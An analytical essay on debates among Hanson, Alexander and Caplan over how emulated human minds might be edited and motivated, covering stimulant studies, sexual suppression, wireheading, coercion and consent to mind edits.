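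Caplan asked on Econlib why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's detailed forecasts would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson's list contains a possible answer, because he expects the most productive people to be married and sociable, but this describes only the average. Marriage may not be what makes them productive, since people with good prospects might find it easier to marry. An employer choosing a thousand people to copy out of billions could also find exceptions, such as a brilliant accountant with no interest in relationships.

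### Human in outline

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's picture of the em economy but thought editing would go much further. He focused on three edits, all based on things doctors or scientists can already do to a brain.

Hanson says ems may try to suppress their sexuality because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander expected this to happen almost as soon as the em era began. He pointed out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexuality.

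Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and unhealthy. An em has no body to harm, and its owner can restore a backup if its mind goes wrong. An editor might also apply the drug's effect to only some parts of the brain. Alexander cited a song by Zack Davis about an em that drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy. He thought its employer wouldn't need to delete it, because a larger simulated dose would bring its attention back to the contract.

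He worried most about wireheading, an edit that stimulates the brain's reward centre directly. He thought it would become almost universal once it took a line of code instead of brain surgery. If employers controlled it, he thought the workers' position would be worse than slavery. Combined with stimulants, it could produce workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything but their task.

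Alexander compares this to an "Ascended Economy", his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with software. Banks run by software replace the shareholders, and the company sells its batteries for trucks that carry materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody is left to enjoy it. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this economy and a world of fully edited ems, who would bear only a vague resemblance to humans.

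Some readers of Overcoming Bias found the prospect less grim. One argued that people are both happiest and most productive in a state of "flow", or complete absorption in a task, so an em that was always in flow would be living in a utopia. Another replied that the only people he knew who pursued nothing but flow were video gamers with poor impulse control, and that they were very unhappy. But those gamers were neglecting other needs. An em whose other needs had been edited out might be perfectly content, which is what Alexander objected to.

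### Repair or replace

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had too little respect for the purposes of human behaviour and mental design. He argued that parts of the mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so an editor would do better to repair, reform and repurpose them than to discard them and start again. He had already made this argument about hunger and pain, and here he applied it to leisure and love.

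He gave breaks as an example. Their benefit doesn't seem to depend much on workers' motivation, so making an em more eager wouldn't remove its need to rest. That is a fair objection to the idea of a permanently drugged workforce, although a spur doing a one-hour task can end before it needs a break.

His next example was mind-wandering, which distracts people from the immediate task but helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. If an em daydreams for a tenth of its working time, its daydreams have to make the other nine-tenths at least 11% more valuable (1 / 0.9) to make up for the lost time. The philosophical contract-drafter might manage this by noticing a flaw in its standard contract, but an employer who raised the dose whenever the em's mind wandered would never learn of the flaw.

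However, copying weakens this defence. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of the contract-drafter. It could let ten of them daydream, using only 0.1% of the firm's working time, and pass on anything useful to the other 990. Mind-wandering would then survive in only 1% of the firm's workers. This would work less well in jobs where each em faces different problems, because one copy's daydreams would seldom help another.

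Hanson also argued that workers who concentrate only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and attend to office politics, and that love and sex can help form and maintain relationships. An em that works 12 hours a day and spends one with its partner could produce about 8% more by working for that hour instead, assuming it didn't get more tired. Love therefore increases the em's total output only if it raises output in the other 12 hours by more than 8%. It might do that for a manager who would otherwise be lonely and distracted, but probably not for an em whose editor removed its need for company.

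Finally, Hanson used Alexander himself as evidence. Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and concentrate harder would make him more productive overall, and thought an em economy would want many copies of him much as he was. Alexander is a good example of the kind of person employers might copy, but no one has tested Hanson's view by comparing him with an edited version.

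Editors would have good reason to keep looking for such a version. One reader of Hanson's reply imagined an em that did the same work with 10% less computing. Employers could pay the inventors of the edit 5% of the em's wages and still save money, so the inventors would collect 5% of the wages in a whole industry until someone found a better edit. Hanson was describing the early em era and offered no long-term assurances that current minds would survive this sort of search. Alexander was looking further ahead, so both could be right.

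### More effort, worse answers

Alexander's prediction about stimulants assumes that a more focused worker does better work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 40 people aged 18 to 35. In four sessions at least a week apart, each person took methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine (an ingredient of Adderall), modafinil and a placebo, in random order and without knowing which was which. In each session they tried to solve eight knapsack problems, twice each. In a knapsack problem, people see the value and weight of several items and try to find the most valuable set that a bag can carry. Each extra item doubles the number of sets, so checking them all quickly becomes impossible.

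The participants clearly tried harder on two of the drugs. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds to each attempt and dextroamphetamine about 19, and people on them moved six or seven more items in and out of the bag. The increases on modafinil were too small to be sure of. But no drug made people significantly more or less likely to find the best answer, which they did about half the time. On the drugs, the bags they packed were worth slightly less, and each move improved the bag by less. The first full bag they tried also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing more at random.

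For an em, the extra effort also costs money. If an attempt normally took two minutes, another 29 seconds would raise the computing bill by 24% and produce a slightly worse answer.

The drugs did most harm to the performance of people who did well without them. Participants whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and the others tended to rise above it. Chance can bring extreme scores back towards the average, but it doesn't normally push them past it. This should worry anyone who wants to give stimulants to ems, since most ems would be copies of unusually able people.

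These results come from single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and from one kind of puzzle. Stimulants may help more with other tasks. *The impact of neuroscience on society* describes reviews that found amphetamine and methylphenidate helped healthy people remember material after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some benefit to memory but no significant improvement in attention. In *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task*, a moderate dose of amphetamine made male mice complete more trials in which they had to work for a reward, though a larger dose made them slower to start.

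A stimulant might therefore suit an em that checks documents all day by a method it already knows, but impair the work of one that has to find the method. An editor who could target particular circuits and try thousands of doses on copies of the same em might avoid this impairment. Today's drugs give little reason to think such an edit exists, but they don't rule it out.

### Losing sexual desire

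There is better evidence that an edit could suppress sexual desire. Doctors treat many prostate cancers by reducing the patient's testosterone to very low levels, and most of these men lose much of their interest in sex. Many also have hot flushes, tiredness and weaker muscles. Muscle weakness wouldn't matter to an em, but an editor would have to make sure that suppressing desire didn't also cause tiredness.

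The treatment doesn't show whether losing desire would make an em a better worker, because the patients are mostly older men with cancer, and their illness and other side effects also affect their work. Men on this treatment can still love their wives, enjoy music and worry about their children, so their cases don't support the idea that people without sexual desire are only superficially human.

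Hanson also draws on the history of eunuchs. He says castrated men have tended to be less aggressive, better at multitasking and more sympathetic, traits an employer might like. But he adds that eunuchs often wanted to marry and many had active sex lives. If ems are similar, an edit that lowered their desire could still leave them wanting partners, so he thinks ems are unlikely to lose interest in love completely, at least in the early em era.

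His forecast that ems keep a fairly strong desire for sex and romance is also partly for convenience. He says a world without sex and romance is harder to analyse, so he assumes that familiar habits continue. That is a sensible way to write about an unfamiliar society, but it means the book's long treatment of em romance isn't independent evidence that romance would survive.

Hanson suggests that ems might turn their own sexual desire off and on. An em that turned it off at work and back on at home could concentrate on its job without giving up its marriage. If its employer controlled this instead, the employer would have no reason to turn the desire back on unless the marriage helped the em work.

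### A switch for the reward centre

The best-known evidence about wireheading comes from rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them press a lever to deliver a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, rats had a short time each day to choose between food and stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

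In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She came to use the stimulator all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust it. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but she soon demanded the device back.

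It's not clear that the stimulation made her happy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and has argued that such electrodes may produce intense wanting with little pleasure. If he is right, an employer could use the reward centre to make an em work frantically without giving it any enjoyment. Alexander's suggestion that liberal wireheading would at least fill the world with pleasure might then be wrong.

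| Who controls the switch | Likely use | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The em | As much stimulation as it can get | Unpaid hardware bills |
| Its clan | Small rewards for good work | The clan's reputation and its members' objections |
| An employer | A reward for each measured result | Cheating, the law and competition for willing workers |
| A thief | Complete obedience | The risk of discovery |

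An em that could stimulate itself freely would have little reason to work and might stop paying for its hardware, much as the rats stopped eating. Koene's argument about reward mechanisms implies that selection would then favour ems that refused the switch or gave it to someone who would make them earn each use.

Employers would have trouble deciding what to reward. If an em got a burst of stimulation for every customer complaint it closed, it would learn to close complaints without solving them. Employers who pay bonuses have the same problem now, but most people on a bonus also care about their customers, their colleagues or their self-respect, which keeps them fairly honest. An em that wanted only the next burst would have no such motive, so its employer would have to measure everything that mattered.

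### Would threats work?

An owner with control over an em's senses could also use pain as a motivator. Hanson, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, argues that pain probably motivates poorly in advanced jobs, since employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan replied that employers don't use it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and according to Caplan they feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time.

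In another post on Econlib, Hanson answered that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for high productivity, and that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical jobs. He thought ems were best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan replied that research on motivation covers people who are free to leave, and that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies, not to produce things. He thought torture would probably make the most productive people more productive if they couldn't quit.

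Caplan calls the Soviet bomb "just one example, but a powerful one", though it is weaker evidence of what threats can achieve than he suggests. The Soviet scientists worked under threat and tested their first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But they also had details of the American design from spies, many of them believed their country needed the bomb, and the state rewarded success with money and honours. The Americans had no design to copy and built theirs in about three years, with scientists who were free to leave, as at least one did. Nobody knows how fast the Soviet scientists would have worked without the threats.

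Caplan's economic argument is stronger. Harsh quotas waste workers if the owner can't tell laziness from bad luck. Suppose a hard-working em produces 100 units on average and its owner punishes any em that produces fewer than 90. If luck changes output with a standard deviation of 10 units, a hard worker falls below 90 about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 units, that happens about once in 2,300 attempts. Caplan expects owners to have very accurate information about ems because most would descend from a few people. Owners would then rarely punish an em that had worked hard, which would make punishment a more effective threat.

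An owner could plausibly know how long a task should take if thousands of copies have already done it. But even an owner who knows a scientist's abilities exactly can't know how long an unsolved research problem should take. Threats would therefore probably work best on ems with routine jobs, which is close to what Hanson says about people.

Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, but this depends on how low they are. If free ems earn 1.1 times the cost of their hardware, an owner who pays only for hardware saves 9% of the wage bill. But Hanson puts wages within roughly a factor of four of that cost, and at four times the cost, the owner saves 75%. The cost of guards and sabotage could easily cancel out a 9% saving, while a 75% saving would be tempting.

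The fearlessness that Hanson predicts would give ems some protection, because an owner would achieve little by threatening to delete an em that doesn't mind ending. Hanson also expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, so an em could end a life that had become unbearable. An owner who wanted to rule by torture would first have to prevent suicide. Someone who had stolen an em would surely do that, but an employer who could copy a willing worker would have little reason to.

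### What ems would choose for themselves

In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published a study of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their traits. Participants were much more reluctant to change traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with other people, than less central ones such as memory. Thinking a drug was immoral made people less likely to want it legalised but didn't predict whether they would take it themselves.

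By analogy, an em might accept a better memory and refuse an edit that made it care less about its husband. But the researchers also found that the preference for altering less central traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves. An employer could similarly tell an em that removing its interest in its family would let it be the dedicated professional it had always been.

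The people in the study were also considering imaginary drugs, under no financial pressure to take them. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* expected that in a low-wage economy some people would consent to extensive changes to their minds if the alternative was starvation, and that a promise not to leave them in abject pain would probably be enough to get their consent. An em in that position would have only a formal choice about being edited.

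The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason to expect resistance, also in 2008. He argued that an agent able to change itself will usually protect its goals, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. An em that wants its daughter to be happy has a reason to refuse an edit that would make it love only accountancy, even if it would enjoy the work afterwards.

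People don't fit this argument perfectly because their goals conflict. Portenoy's patient wanted the stimulator and also wanted her family to take it away. Someone who hates his jealousy might welcome having it edited out, and a married em might ask for help with an unwelcome passion for a colleague. Goal protection therefore gives ems a reason to remove motives they don't endorse, even though it makes them cautious about losing the ones they do.

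An em edited to love only accountancy also has a reason to refuse to be changed back. Suppose that each subjective year 1% of unedited ems accept such an edit and 0.1% of edited ems reverse it. The edited share rises towards 91% (1 / 1.1), even though 99% of unedited ems refuse each year. It would reach about 45% after 63 subjective years, which is 23 calendar days for ems running a thousand times faster than people. This gives a clan another reason to keep some members unedited, since they could decide whether to reverse an edit.

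### Work without play

Motives can also change without anyone controlling the process, as Bostrom warned in the 2004 essay that Shulman cited. Humour, love, games, art and conversation helped our ancestors to succeed, perhaps partly by displaying qualities that were hard to fake. Bostrom worried that these activities might no longer be worth the time and effort they take. For example, an em could show its intelligence through test scores or the records of a thousand identical copies, instead of through wit.

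*Superintelligence 18* summarises how Bostrom developed the worry in his later book. He thought it unclear whether emulations would be happy to work all the time. Employers might choose people who enjoy work, and happiness might help them work harder, but it may not remain useful just because it was in the past. In the long run, minds might lack consciousness or any valuable experience if such designs earned more, which could leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

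In the most extreme version of this editing, an em would keep its intellect but lose its self-awareness. Tom West suggested this in a comment on Econlib as a way to solve the problem of motivating ems. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that an editor could remove while leaving the rest of the brain working, which is a good reply for early ems. West thought that people able to emulate a brain would understand it far better than we do, especially with so many copies to experiment on. They disagree about how quickly editors could learn to change a brain they didn't design.

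An editor could also separate enjoyment from play by leaving an em's enjoyment intact and attaching it entirely to work. Hanson would probably count this as a good life, since he points out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. Alexander wouldn't, because he values the variety of things people want as well as how satisfied they are. No experiment could settle their disagreement, even one showing that the edited em was happy.

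Play might last longest among ems that no longer have to compete. Slate Star Codex describes an em that would cost $100 a year to run at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed it would cost ten cents a year, which 1% interest on $10 in savings would cover. The em could then spend all its time on games, love affairs and poetry without an employer's approval. It would experience only about a week of leisure every 19 calendar years, and a war or bank failure in that time could end its retirement.
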